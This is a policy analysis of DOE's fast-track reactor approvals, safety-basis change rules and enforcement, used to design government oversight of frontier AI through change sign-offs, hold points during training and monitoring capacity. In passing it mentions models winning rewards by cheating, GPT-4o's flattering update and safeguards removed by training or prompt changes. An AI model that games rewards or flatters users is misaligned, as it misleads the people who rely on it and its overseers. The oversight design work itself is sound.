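On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which created a Reactor Pilot Program at DOE. Under the order, the Energy Secretary "shall approve at least three reactors", with the goal of bringing each to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. DOE had just over 13 months to review untested designs, approve some of them and oversee their construction. Construction of a research reactor typically takes at least two years, according to Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024.

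The test reactor program is the closest existing test of DOE's approval process on new technology built by private firms. In August 2025 the department selected 11 projects from ten companies. According to Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), the companies had to use their own money and sites and get DOE's authorization, but they did not need an NRC license. DOE offered them faster approval. They were more like AI companies than like a contractor at Los Alamos, because they owned the designs and had investors waiting for results.

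### How DOE arranged the reviews

The procedure is set out in the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), technical standard DOE-STD-1271. A company signs a contract with DOE and then submits three documents in turn:

1. A nuclear safety design agreement settles which requirements apply, how the company will analyze accidents, and how large the worst dose could be.
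2. A preliminary documented safety analysis follows when the design is about half complete.
3. The final documented safety analysis, with the technical safety requirements, describes the reactor as built.

DOE aims to approve each document or send significant comments within 45 days of formally accepting it, at most half the time it allows for the annual update of an existing facility's safety basis. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a small test reactor is simpler than a plutonium plant and reviewers can discuss drafts with the company beforehand.

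The Office of Nuclear Energy has its own safety basis approval authority, who approves all three documents. After a single readiness review, the Secretary decides whether a new reactor may start. The company then expands the reactor's operation in steps, stopping at each hold point until it gets permission to continue. The company recommends the hold points, and the approval authority accepts or changes them.

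DOE describes the pathway as "using the minimum requirements necessary" for safety and security. A company may propose an industry standard, or one it wrote itself, in place of most DOE orders, but it may not replace the procedures that protect employees who raise concerns or disagree on technical grounds. Reviewers must limit their comments to the safety of workers and the public. When they attend a company's own design reviews, they observe and speak up only about a clear departure from a requirement.

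A privately funded company may begin construction as early as the law permits, but it cannot bring in nuclear material above the category 3 threshold until it has passed the readiness review and received startup approval. This keeps the hazard out of the building until DOE has decided. But the company has spent most of its money by the time reviewers see the final analysis, and a major objection then could require it to rebuild the reactor.

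To speed up applications, DOE created a "concierge team" with members from the Secretary's office, the general counsel's office and the Office of Nuclear Energy. Under its *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities*, each member reports directly to the Secretary for this work, and the members from the Secretary's office make the final decisions on removing barriers. The team does not review safety, but a reviewer who delays an application can expect to hear from people who work for the official who will decide on startup.

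About 30 DOE experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC reviewed the 11 designs, an average of roughly four per design. In November 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy asked universities for volunteers to help with "anticipated resource constraints", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*, an NPR report.

### The rewritten orders

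While companies were preparing their applications, DOE rewrote the orders they would have to follow. NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new versions before the public could see them. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that DOE had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original text, and had shared the new orders with the companies.

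| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation exposure | Keep doses as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Keep doses within the legal limit |
| Responsibility for equipment | One named engineer for each critical safety system | No such requirement |
| Accident investigation | Required above a set worker dose | Required above a higher dose |
| Discharges to public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
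| Protection of water supplies | Use the best available technology | No such requirement |
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

Page counts are a poor measure of safety, and some of the deleted text was probably redundant. Huff thought the rule on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable was worth reconsidering, because managers had often applied it too strictly. In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing the same language from its own regulations without changing its dose limits. Deleting the requirement for a named engineer is harder to defend, because an engineer costs little compared with a reactor and, on a new design, may be the only person who knows how a particular system is supposed to behave. Security rules also matter more for some of these designs, because their uranium is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary power plants.

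The rewrite left the main structure of the safety analysis in place. DOE kept the 25-rem guideline and added a nonbinding design goal of 5 rem for the worst design basis accident. The rewritten facility safety order still requires several layers of protection, safety-class systems that work despite any single failure, and a federal review under the usual standard. The order also shows signs of haste. One passage lets the assistant secretary decide whether a design may omit multiple barriers against a release, while another gives that decision to the safety basis approval authority.

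DOE published the orders in early 2026, after NPR's report and a Freedom of Information Act request. The department said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining standards. But *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that the copies NPR had seen in January had "Approved" on their covers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a memo that month ending the rule on keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, but DOE had begun deleting the rule from the orders as early as the previous August.

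DOE could do this quietly because orders, unlike regulations, need no public notice. The ban on operating without an approved safety basis is a regulation and stayed in force throughout, but officials had removed most of the content from many of the documents beneath it without telling anyone outside the program. An AI program could require staff to publish each revision of its technical documents before it takes effect, and staff could still work quickly.

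### Arguments over the program

Supporters say the United States had stopped building prototypes. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that nuclear companies have often gone straight from paper designs and component tests to a full commercial plant, where mistakes are most expensive to fix. A small test reactor lets a company find out earlier that a part does not fit or that a model is wrong. Isaiah Taylor, the founder of Valar Atomics, told NPR that real operating data will make later reactors safer and that the NRC is not built for research and development. DOE's laboratories, by contrast, have built and reviewed experimental reactors for decades.

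A small reactor also has a less severe worst case than a large one, as Nick Touran, an independent nuclear consultant, pointed out. This is the supporters' best safety argument, because it holds even if the reviewers make mistakes. But the argument depends on where the reactor is. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that a small reactor near a town, without emergency plans for the surrounding area, could put more people at risk than a larger one at a remote site.

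Critics object mainly to the deadline. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, said of the combination of deadline, political pressure and secrecy, "This is how to have an accident." Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that nobody can predict how long it will take to assess an unfamiliar design. Even Breakthrough Journal, which defends the program, concedes that the administration chose 4 July for effect and that the date had no technical basis.

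Christopher Hanson, another former NRC chair, doubted that shorter orders would save time. Without detailed rules on how to comply, each company has to work out with DOE what will be acceptable. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, added that the old orders had helped companies comply with other laws. A company that relied on the softer wording about sewers could break the Clean Water Act without realizing it.

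### What happened by November 2026

The program met its target. DOE-authorized reactors reached criticality on these dates:

| Reactor | Company | Site | First criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | About 1 July |
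| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Private land near Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

The Department of Energy (2026) declared the president's goal fulfilled when Deployable Energy's Unity became the third reactor to reach criticality. But Unity came through a newer DOE initiative, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, not the pilot program (Nuclear News, *Oklo’s Isotope Test Reactor achieves criticality*, 2026). The order had asked for three reactors in the pilot itself. Aalo's reactor became the pilot's third to reach criticality in the early hours of 4 July, only eight months after the company broke ground.

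The other eight of the 11 pilot designs missed the date, although the order did not require all of them to meet it. Their progress better shows how long the reviews took. Radiant submitted its preliminary analysis in early November 2025, and Radiant (2025) said this started a 45-day approval period. Radiant (2026) announced the approval on 9 February, about three months after the submission, so the reviewers did not simply sign on day 45. DOE may still have kept to its own standard, since the clock starts only when it accepts a document and stops when it sends comments.

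Ted Garrish, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told a Senate committee before the deadline that four reactors had approved safety analyses. Exchange Monitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July* lists preliminary approvals for Aalo, Antares, Radiant and Valar. Last Energy received preliminary approval in May. It received final approval in October, when its pilot facility in Texas was already standing, but still faced a readiness review, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). Deep Fission, which plans to put its reactor underground, was at an earlier stage and received safety design approval in August (World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026)).

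DOE authorized startup of Oklo's Groves reactor in July after a readiness review (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026), and the reactor went critical on 5 August. DOE did not clear the last hold point for unrestricted operation until November, about three months later (World Nuclear News, *US test reactor cleared for operations*, 2026).

Public announcements through November 2026 mention no accident at the five reactors and no design that DOE refused outright. This is weak evidence of careful review, because DOE and the companies wrote most of the announcements and have little reason to publicize a submission that reviewers sent back or a fault they found late. The reactors have also run for a few months at most, and some of them could hardly have caused a serious accident.

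### Zero power and full power

The Antares, Valar and Aalo tests were "zero-power" demonstrations, in which the chain reaction sustains itself at a level so low that the fuel barely warms. Such a test shows whether the fuel and control systems behave as calculated. It leaves most of the safety case untested, because the main danger in a reactor comes from heat and radioactive fission products, and a reactor at zero power makes very little of either.

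The difference is greatest after shutdown. Fission products go on decaying when the chain reaction stops, and after a long run they initially give off about 6 percent of the reactor's operating power. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Reactor Pilot Program Update* lists Radiant's Kaleidos test unit at 3.5 megawatts of heat, so right after shutdown from full power it would still produce:

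3.5 megawatts × 0.06 = 0.21 megawatts, or about 210 kilowatts

The fuel keeps getting hotter unless something carries that heat away. Oklo's planned 60-megawatt Pluto reactor would produce about 3.6 megawatts of it. Mark-0 does not have this problem. According to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026), Antares built it without the heat removal and power conversion equipment that its planned commercial model will need.

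The Department of Energy nonetheless announced that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That is true of Mark-0 at zero power, but the test provides little evidence about the safety of the commercial model, whose cooling nobody has yet tested in a working reactor. An independent regulator would have had less reason to describe a physics test that way.

Radiant's test would be more informative. The company received its first fuel on 1 July and planned a full-power run that summer. *Five Phase Testing Program Targets More Than 150 Hours at Full Power* (Radiant, 2026) describes a run of more than 150 hours without operator intervention. Radiant's reactor, Kaleidos, was not among the five that had gone critical by early August. Oklo calls Groves a low-power test reactor, so its clearance for unrestricted operation also falls well short of a test at power-plant scale.

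Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the energy policy group ClearPath, concluded from the four criticalities by July that programs led by industry and enabled by government are the fastest way from design to demonstration. The dates support their claim about speed but don't show whether the faster reviews were good enough, because a mistake in the accident analysis of a zero-power reactor would probably have hurt nobody. The hard cases for the new pathway are the reactors that will run hot. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that supports nuclear power, said in Nuclear News that the July goal would "just be more noise" on a day of fireworks. That goes too far, since the companies built working hardware and took it through a federal review.

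### From the pilot to the rest of the department

DOE's approval may also make it easier to get a commercial license. The NRC agreed with DOE to create a faster route for designs that the department has authorized and tested, and said it would build on sound DOE work without repeating it. A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants submit analyses and test data from DOE's program, but the commission still judges the safety of each commercial project independently. Macfarlane worries that dozens or hundreds of reactors could end up depending on one hurried analysis. The rule addresses that concern if NRC staff have the time and freedom to redo the important calculations. Otherwise, a power plant could be licensed on the basis of a review that was adequate for a physics experiment.

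The pilot's methods have also spread within DOE. Project Velocity, the department's review of about 80 of its orders, led to the August 2026 package of rewritten directives. Several features of those directives, including the 14-day rulings on exemptions and the Secretary's decision on starting new reactors, had appeared a year earlier in the rules for test reactors. Some rules that DOE first wrote for small experimental reactors now also cover plants that handle kilograms of plutonium.

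In a separate change, DOE has delegated some construction project approvals to the directors of its laboratories, a subject of the Government Accountability Office's report GAO-26-108520. The directors, most of whom work for the contractor, decide whether a project should go ahead as planned, but their approval does not replace approval of the safety basis. In practice, it can still affect the safety decision, because a federal reviewer will find it harder to turn back a project that a director has already approved and that is partly built.

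### When the approver also promotes the work

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated the two roles, partly because they conflicted, and the NRC began work in 1975. The pilot program put safety approval for a group of private reactors back in a department whose nuclear energy office exists to get reactors built.

At a meeting with company executives in June 2025, Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer responsible for carrying out the president's orders, said, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." He added that the officials overseeing safety would do whatever they needed to keep the government from stopping companies before 4 July. A reviewer who heard this would know that the department's leaders feared delaying a safe reactor. The Secretary would hear about such a delay within days, whereas a weak analysis that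 the reviewer passed might go unnoticed for years, as at PF-4.

Oklo's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge DOE's approvals. In 2022 the NRC denied the company a license for its Aurora reactor, citing "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo never resubmitted that application. In June 2026 DOE's Idaho office approved the preliminary safety analysis for the first Aurora. Oklo says it kept working on its safety analyses before and after the denial, so it may well have filled the gaps. DOE may also have required less than the NRC did. The NRC publishes many of the documents behind its decisions, but DOE's pilot program has been far less open. Without the safety analysis and DOE's evaluation of it, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

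Wright sat on Oklo's board until he became Energy Secretary in February 2025. The company says it won its places in the program through open competition, and NPR did not report that the connection influenced any decision. Even so, under DOE's pathway the Secretary decides whether each new reactor can start up, including Oklo's. A rule requiring officials to recuse themselves from applications by their former companies would protect both the officials and the public.

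Some evidence points the other way. DOE kept the dose guideline, borrowed reviewers from the independent regulator, and took longer to review Radiant's analysis than the company expected. It let most of the projects miss the deadline. Groves had to wait for its readiness review and then for its hold points, even though a start before 4 July would have added to the celebration.

But DOE needed only three reactors and had 11 candidates, so it could meet the president's goal with the simplest ones and give the others more time. Each reviewer would have been under much more pressure if DOE had chosen only three candidates.

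### What a race to AGI would share

An AGI program would probably have no such reserve. It might have only one or two contractors capable of the largest training run, and refusing either could stop the program. It could fund several contractors or approaches so that reviewers could reject one without the program failing.

The wording of the target matters too. A president who believed that a rival country was months ahead could order an official to approve a training run by a set date, just as Executive Order 14301 directed the Secretary to approve at least three reactors. The official could then choose only which system to approve. An order to complete the review by a set date would also create urgency, but the official could still refuse approval.

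The deadline itself would be harder to resist in an AGI race. Missing 4 July would have embarrassed the administration and done little other harm. Officials who asked for more time in an AGI race would have to answer the accusation that they were giving a rival the lead, and the intelligence behind it might be classified. They would need their own access to that intelligence, because they would have to know how close the rival is to weigh the benefit of another month of testing against the risk of delaying.

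The nuclear program started with its least dangerous tests, at zero power, and an AI program could copy that by testing a new method in small models first. The comparison fails for the largest training run, because its purpose is to create abilities that smaller models lack. The finished model can't be run at zero power, so the closest equivalent is to run a few copies on an isolated network, with hold points before the contractor adds users, tools or internet access. The reactor standard lets the company recommend its own hold points. For a frontier model, the government should choose at least some of them, since the contractor has the most to gain from placing them where it expects no trouble.

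## Changes after approval

A facility begins to differ from its approved safety basis soon after it opens. Pumps wear out, engineers move pipes, managers bring in a new process, and somebody finds a mistake in an old calculation. A plant could hardly run if DOE had to approve every change, but if no change needed approval, DOE's safety evaluation report would soon be out of date. Section 830.203 sets out the unreviewed safety question process, which the contractor uses to determine which changes it may make alone and which it must take back to DOE.

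### Which changes go back to DOE

Four situations set off the process: a change to the facility as the safety analysis describes it, a change to its procedures, a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe, and a sign that the analysis itself may be wrong. Temporary changes count too. For a proposed change, the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) has the contractor ask:

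- Could it make an accident in the safety analysis more likely, or its consequences worse?
- Could it make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more likely, or its consequences worse?
- Could it create an accident or malfunction of a different type from any in the analysis?

A yes to any part is a "positive determination", and the contractor needs DOE's approval before it acts. If every answer is no, it can act without approval. The word "could" sets a low threshold for a yes. The NRC lets the owner of a commercial reactor proceed without its approval if the increase is no more than minimal, but DOE's definition makes no exception for minimal increases.

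Much routine work never reaches these questions. Staff called screeners set aside calibrations, identical replacements and other maintenance. Contractors also exclude some classes of change in advance, such as editorial corrections to procedures and drawings, which are on a list by EFCOG, the contractors' own group. A small difference can separate maintenance from a change. In the plutonium workshop, replacing a fan motor with an identical one is maintenance, but installing a different motor with the same airflow is a change. If the new motor tolerates less heat, it could fail in the kind of fire the fans are there to deal with.

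A change to a piece of equipment can matter even if the safety analysis doesn't mention that equipment. DOE's example is a drinking-water pipe rerouted above the electrical controls of a safety system, where a leak could disable them.

Under the text in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, a contractor that discovers its safety analysis may be inadequate must put or keep the facility in a safe condition, notify DOE, determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question, and promptly report the result. It must also send DOE an evaluation of the situation before it lifts any restrictions.

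### A yes and a no

In 2019 the contractor at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant made a positive determination about moving a 300-gallon fuel tank. The reason was that fuel from the tank could feed a burning pool in the building where workers receive waste, and the dose from such a fire could be higher than the analysis had assumed. The contractor restricted the tank's movement in several areas, including on the hoist that carries waste underground, and sent DOE a proposed solution in July. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board were not satisfied with it and thought a permanent ban on carrying the tank on the hoist would hardly affect operations.

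A negative determination leaves less of a public record, because the contractor reports its determinations on proposed changes only in an annual summary to DOE. DOE's guide gives the example of a light fixture that workers might drop on a glovebox during a job. The safety analysis would normally already cover objects striking gloveboxes, so the falling fixture is neither a new type of accident nor a worse one. But a crane beside the building could fall and hit harder than any impact in the analysis, so the contractor would have to put it through the process.

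### The contractor judges its own changes

DOE approves the contractor's procedure for determining whether a change needs DOE approval, but the contractor makes each determination. The contractor has an incentive to answer no, because a yes means paperwork and a wait before work can start. The detailed advice on how to decide is in a guide, which contractors do not have to follow.

Errors can surface when DOE questions the annual summary or when contractors audit themselves. EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments* describes one such audit of the unreviewed safety question (USQ) process, done before a review by NNSA's safety staff. It checked training records and procedures, then examined determinations facility by facility. Another EFCOG practice relies on experts to work through the questions more efficiently, and DOE judged it capable of equivalent results. This is sensible where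 such experts are available, but the Safety Board found that several DOE-approved procedures set no training requirements for screeners.

Delay is a further problem with discoveries. DOE's guidance gives a contractor hours or days, "but not weeks", to decide whether a concern is real enough to declare. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020) measured how long four sites took.

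| Site | Concerns examined | Declared | Average days to decide | Average days to make a determination | Average days to send DOE the evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 80 | 20 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36 | 63 |
| Pantex | 98 | 54 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 41.7 | 57 |
| Savannah River | 22 | 17 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 49 | 57 |
| Y-12 | 50 | 15 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 33 | 50 |

*Cases from 2016 to 2020, over periods of about two to three years. The totals add averages from slightly different sets of cases, so they are approximate.*

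Some cases took much longer than average. Y-12, for example, took 109 days to declare one problem. The averages also exclude any time before the official count began. Savannah River recorded zero days for a problem that someone had discovered about nine days earlier.

On 11 June 2018, the Board's staff questioned whether Los Alamos was using the right dose factors for heat-source plutonium. The answer depended on how readily the material dissolves, which affects the calculated dose from every accident involving it. Laboratory staff held meetings for 37 days before entering the concern in the formal process. They declared the problem and restricted operations on day 65, and the determination was positive.

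Time limits were not shorter where the hazards were greater, either. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant set the shortest fixed limit, three business days, saying it wanted to avoid disrupting waste shipments. Los Alamos and Pantex, where accidents could be far worse for the public, gave themselves much longer. DOE had meanwhile made these cases harder for headquarters to follow. In October 2017 it stopped requiring contractors to enter each declaration in its department-wide incident system, and it did not replace the entry with a formal notice to headquarters.

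### What DOE changed in October 2020

Until 2020, a contractor had to send DOE its updated safety analysis every year "for approval" (see the old text of the regulation from the U.S. Department of Energy). Amendments in October 2020 ended that annual approval, though contractors still send DOE the current analysis each year. DOE now commits to reviewing it only at first submission, after a positive determination or major modification, or when it has reason to believe that part of the analysis is inadequate or has changed substantially.

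When DOE proposed the change in the Federal Register (2018), it explained that contractors already needed approval for any change that raised an unreviewed safety question, so the annual update made DOE approve the same changes twice. DOE said the second approval had caused "unnecessary review iterations without providing additional safety benefit". According to a 2017 internal memo, one year's review at a complex facility could still be going on when the next year's update arrived.

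The amendments also removed the question, which contractors used to ask, of whether a change could reduce "a margin of safety", a phrase the rule never defined. DOE had copied the idea from the NRC, which dropped it in 1999 after 30 years of argument about what it meant. DOE surveyed past determinations and found nothing that was identified by this question alone. That is a good reason to delete it, and better evidence than DOE offered for ending annual approval.

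In its 2020 recommendation on aging facilities, DNFSB had opposed ending annual approval. The Department of Energy (2020) rejected five parts of the recommendation that June because it was still writing the rule. After the rule came out, the Board, of which Summers was then vice chair, revised its recommendation and reaffirmed it in June 2021. It had three main objections:

- **Small changes add up.** Each may pass on its own, and nobody at DOE has to look at the total.
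- **Old errors survive.** Contractors declare possible faults in their analyses many times a year, so another look at an approved analysis often has something to find.
- **Temporary fixes can last.** A contractor may run for years under special restrictions after a discovery. The rule does not clearly require DOE to approve those restrictions, and the annual update had been the occasion for doing so.

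The Board also reported that some contractors gave themselves a "grace period" to fix a problem before declaring it, during which the facility ran outside its safety basis without DOE's knowledge. Ending annual approval makes DOE depend more on a process in which contractors can delay declaring problems.

The energy secretary accepted the recommendation in September 2021, but this committed the department to little. According to the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision* (2021), DOE still considered the amended rule adequate, agreed to study the review process without conceding that it had a safety problem, and would not commit to changing the regulation.

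DOE was right that approving the same change twice wastes reviewers' time. But DOE could have used the annual review to compare the whole facility with the one it first approved. It could have kept that comparison, perhaps every three years, and dropped the rest.

### What counts as a change to an AI system

DOE's questions need little rewording for AI. A developer would ask whether a change could make a harm in the safety case more likely or more serious, weaken a safeguard, or create a kind of harm that the safety case does not cover. The table applies these questions to five common changes.

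| Change | The developer could decide alone | A new sign-off | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Corrections to facts or style, if a fixed set of safety tests stays within approved limits | Training that teaches new skills, uses a new type of reinforcement learning task, or moves a test result outside the limits | A little training can remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill |
| Tools and permissions | Another read-only source of a type that reviewers tested | The first ability to run code on outside systems, spend money, or alter logs and monitors | The same weights can now cause a new type of accident |
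| Compute per answer | Anything up to the highest level tested | Anything above it | Longer reasoning can reveal abilities that the tests missed |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Product facts, format and tone, after automatic tests | Changes to what the model may refuse, whom it obeys, or where it may act | Instructions can act as a safeguard, and a few words can remove one |
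| Copies working together | More copies serving separate users, up to an approved total | Copies that share a task or memory, or teams larger than those tested | A team can split up a task that one copy would refuse or fail |

Rules on changes after approval should also cover the system prompt. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, after the company changed code and instructions around the model. The change was live for about 16 hours. xAI reported that the underlying model had played no part, so a rule that covered only new weights would not have applied to the change.

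The number of copies matters because people have to supervise them. Suppose each copy takes 1,000 actions a day, a monitor flags one action in 10,000, and staff can investigate 50 alerts a day. Staff could then investigate every alert from 500 copies. With 5,000 copies, nine out of ten alerts would go uninvestigated, even though neither the model nor the monitor had changed.

DOE's low threshold for review would not work for further training. Any update to the weights could make some harm slightly more likely, so nearly every update would go to the government. An AI program needs a tolerance, measured from the version the government last approved. If a developer may raise a risk score by 2 percent with each update and compares each version only with the previous one, 20 updates could raise the score by 49 percent (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). Comparing each version with the approved one limits the total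 increase to 2 percent without a new sign-off.

AI developers have already encountered the problem with small changes that the Safety Board described. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering. The company later explained that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might together have caused the problem. Its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

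Discoveries about a model need their own rule, because they can make it more dangerous even when the model itself hasn't changed. Somebody may publish a way around its safeguards, or find a prompt that brings out a skill the tests missed. The developer should then restrict the model before investigating. The Los Alamos case suggests that the time limit for responding should start when anyone, inside or outside the company, raises the concern in writing. The limit should be shortest for the most dangerous systems.

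### How many reviews would overlap

Even with minor changes left to the developer, new models come quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted four Google DeepMind models in seven weeks in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the last of them on 18 November. Suppose that the four came at even intervals over those 49 days, about 16.3 days apart, and that each had entered government review on the day it actually came out. The average number under review is then the length of a review divided by the interval between models. For a 45-day review:

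45 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 2.8

| Length of each review | Most of the four under review at once | Average under review if the pace continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30 days, the most that the June 2026 executive order allows for voluntary early access | 2 | 1.8 |
| 45 days, DOE's target for each test reactor document | 3 | 2.8 |
| 90 days, the low end of DOE's aim for annual updates | 4 | 5.5 |
| 120 days, the high end | 4 | 7.3 |

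If each review needed six people full time, one developer at this pace would occupy about 17 reviewers with 45-day reviews and 33 with 90-day reviews. Three such developers would occupy about 50 or 100 reviewers, while CAISI probably had a few dozen technical staff in 2025.

With too few reviewers, the queue would never clear. An office that can run two 45-day reviews at a time finishes one every 22.5 days on average, while a new model arrives every 16.3 days. The backlog grows by about six models a year, and a model submitted at the end of the first year would wait more than four months for its review to begin. By then the developer would have several newer models, and officials would be under heavy pressure to approve the old one with little scrutiny.

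A developer facing a 45-day review would probably combine several small releases into one large one. That would reduce the number of reviews but make each one harder, and it could delay safety fixes. The Safety Board saw something similar at DOE sites, where contractors and officials put off fixing known faults until the next annual update.

### Ways to cut the load

An **approved operating range** would save the most work. The government would approve a model for any use within stated limits, such as a maximum number of copies, a list of permitted tools, a ceiling on compute per answer and a band of test scores. DOE's technical safety requirements set limits for a building in much the same way. Reviewers would have to test the model at the edges of the range, including at several limits at once, because a model that is safe with many copies or with internet access may not be safe with both.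 The government would lose the chance to review the model again before the developer moved to the most dangerous combination of conditions within the range. The limits would also provide no protection against hazards that nobody thought to limit.

**Approving families of models** would let one full review cover several related versions, with a short check for each. If two of the four Google models had needed only the short check, the average number of 45-day reviews would have fallen from 2.8 to 1.4. The risk is that related models differ in capability or safeguards. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index, although both share the Gemini 4 name. A smaller version can also lose safeguards the larger one had. DOE advises contractors that the results of a determination at one facility generally do not carry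 over to another. A family approval should therefore cover only models that are no more capable than the one reviewers tested, and each model should have to pass the safeguard tests itself.

The government could also rely on **audits after the fact**, letting developers make more changes without prior approval and then checking a sample. Suppose a developer makes 500 determinations in a year and gets ten wrong. An auditor who picks 50 at random will find one error on average and has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling the riskiest categories more heavily would improve the odds. But an audit comes after people have used the changed model, and if someone has copied its weights, the developer cannot recover the copies. Audits suit prompt wording and routine updates, where a developer can undo a mistake in minutes, but they are a poor substitute for approval of new tools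 or a new level of capability.

Under all three methods, the developer judges whether a change fits within the approval, so the government would need a complete log of changes, including those the developer decided not to report. DOE's annual summary comes too late. An automatic log that reviewers could search at any time would take the developer little effort.

### Hold points in a long training run

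A large training run changes the model continuously for months, so a single approval at the start relies on a forecast. Hold points let reviewers compare the forecast with the model as it develops. DOE similarly advises contractors who modify a facility in stages to evaluate the facility's condition after each stage as well as at the end, because an unfinished modification can create dangers that the finished one does not.

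It makes more sense to place hold points at the largest amount of compute already approved and at each doubling after that, because capability tends to rise with each doubling. Evenly spaced hold points would come too late. Suppose the largest approved run used 10²⁶ operations and a new one will use 10²⁷ over 100 days at a steady rate. The new run passes the old limit on day 10. With hold points at each quarter of the run, reviewers would first look on day 25, when the run would have used 2.5 times as much compute as the largest approved run. Hold points at 10²⁶ and each doubling would fall on days 10, 20, 40 and 80.

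If the run uses 300,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, stopping it costs about $14 million a day, or roughly $170 million for four three-day stops. The developer could instead keep training while reviewers test a saved copy of the model. Three more days of training after day 40 adds only 7.5 percent more compute, which is a small risk if the results so far match the forecast. The run should still stop automatically if the reviewers find something unexpected or haven't answered by a fixed time. Without that deadline, a shortage of reviewers would let training continue past the hold point without review.

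A half-trained model is also hard to judge because developers usually bring out many of its abilities in later stages. Testers would need to give the saved copy a short version of that later training before measuring it. Reinforcement learning needs different hold points, because a model can gain skills or bad habits there with comparatively little compute. Reviewers could require a pause when a score on a dangerous task crosses a set threshold, when the model begins to win rewards by cheating, or when the developer introduces a new type of task. If staff want to use an unfinished copy to work on the company's own code, they should treat that as internal deployment and get separate approval.

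## Enforcement and outside oversight

A contractor that exceeds an operating limit, or makes a change without the DOE approval it needed, breaks a federal regulation. DOE can fine it, cut its fee, stop its work or give the contract to another firm. DOE's own mistakes are harder to correct, because it both approves safety bases and enforces them. The main outside check on DOE is the Safety Board, which has had only one member since October 2025 and can't get some of the documents it has asked for.

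### Fines and fees

The Price-Anderson Amendments Act lets DOE fine the contractors whose accident liability it covers. The maximum was $100,000 per violation per day in 1988 and had risen with inflation to about $260,000 by 2025. Under Part 820, DOE's enforcement staff investigate possible violations, often ones the contractor has reported itself, and send a preliminary notice with any proposed fine. The contractor has 30 days to reply and can contest a final notice before an administrative law judge. DOE can reduce the fine by up to half if the contractor found and reported the violation promptly, and further if it fixed the problem quickly.

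At the weapons sites, enforcement staff only recommend a fine, and NNSA's administrator, who is also responsible for delivering the weapons, makes the decision. The 1988 law exempted several nonprofit contractors from fines, including the University of California at Los Alamos. Congress ended that exemption for new contracts in 2005, but a nonprofit's fines still can't exceed the fee it earns in a year.

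| Event | Fine | Cut in fee | Size of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste drums burst at the Idaho site, 2018 | About $580,000 | Not part of the fine | About $1.4 billion over five years |
| Four safety events at Los Alamos, 2021, including a contaminated worker and a flood | None | Nearly $1.5 million | More than $3 billion a year |
| Los Alamos drum that burst in the New Mexico repository, 2014 | None | About $57 million | About $2 billion a year |

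The Idaho fine was about 0.04 percent of the contract's value. In both Los Alamos cases, the government cited the contractor for violations but waived the fine because it had already cut the contractor's fee. Most of the money in these contracts pays for staff and materials, so the fee is a better measure of what the contractor stands to lose than the contract's value.

DOE's standard contract clause lets it withhold 26 to 100 percent of a contractor's fee for the most serious safety failures, and smaller shares for lesser ones. DOE can also order work to stop, and the contractor then gets no extra fee or time for the delay. A contractor can't charge DOE for a fine, but it can usually charge for the repairs.

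Suppose a contractor would lose $2 million in fee by missing a delivery date, and could meet the date by breaking an operating limit. If breaking the limit carries a one-in-four chance of a $600,000 fine, the expected fine is $150,000, and the contractor comes out ahead by breaking it. If it also carries a one-in-20 chance of losing a $50 million annual fee, the expected loss rises by $2.5 million, and the contractor does better to deliver late. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat to the annual fee, provided DOE is willing to withhold it from a contractor it depends on.

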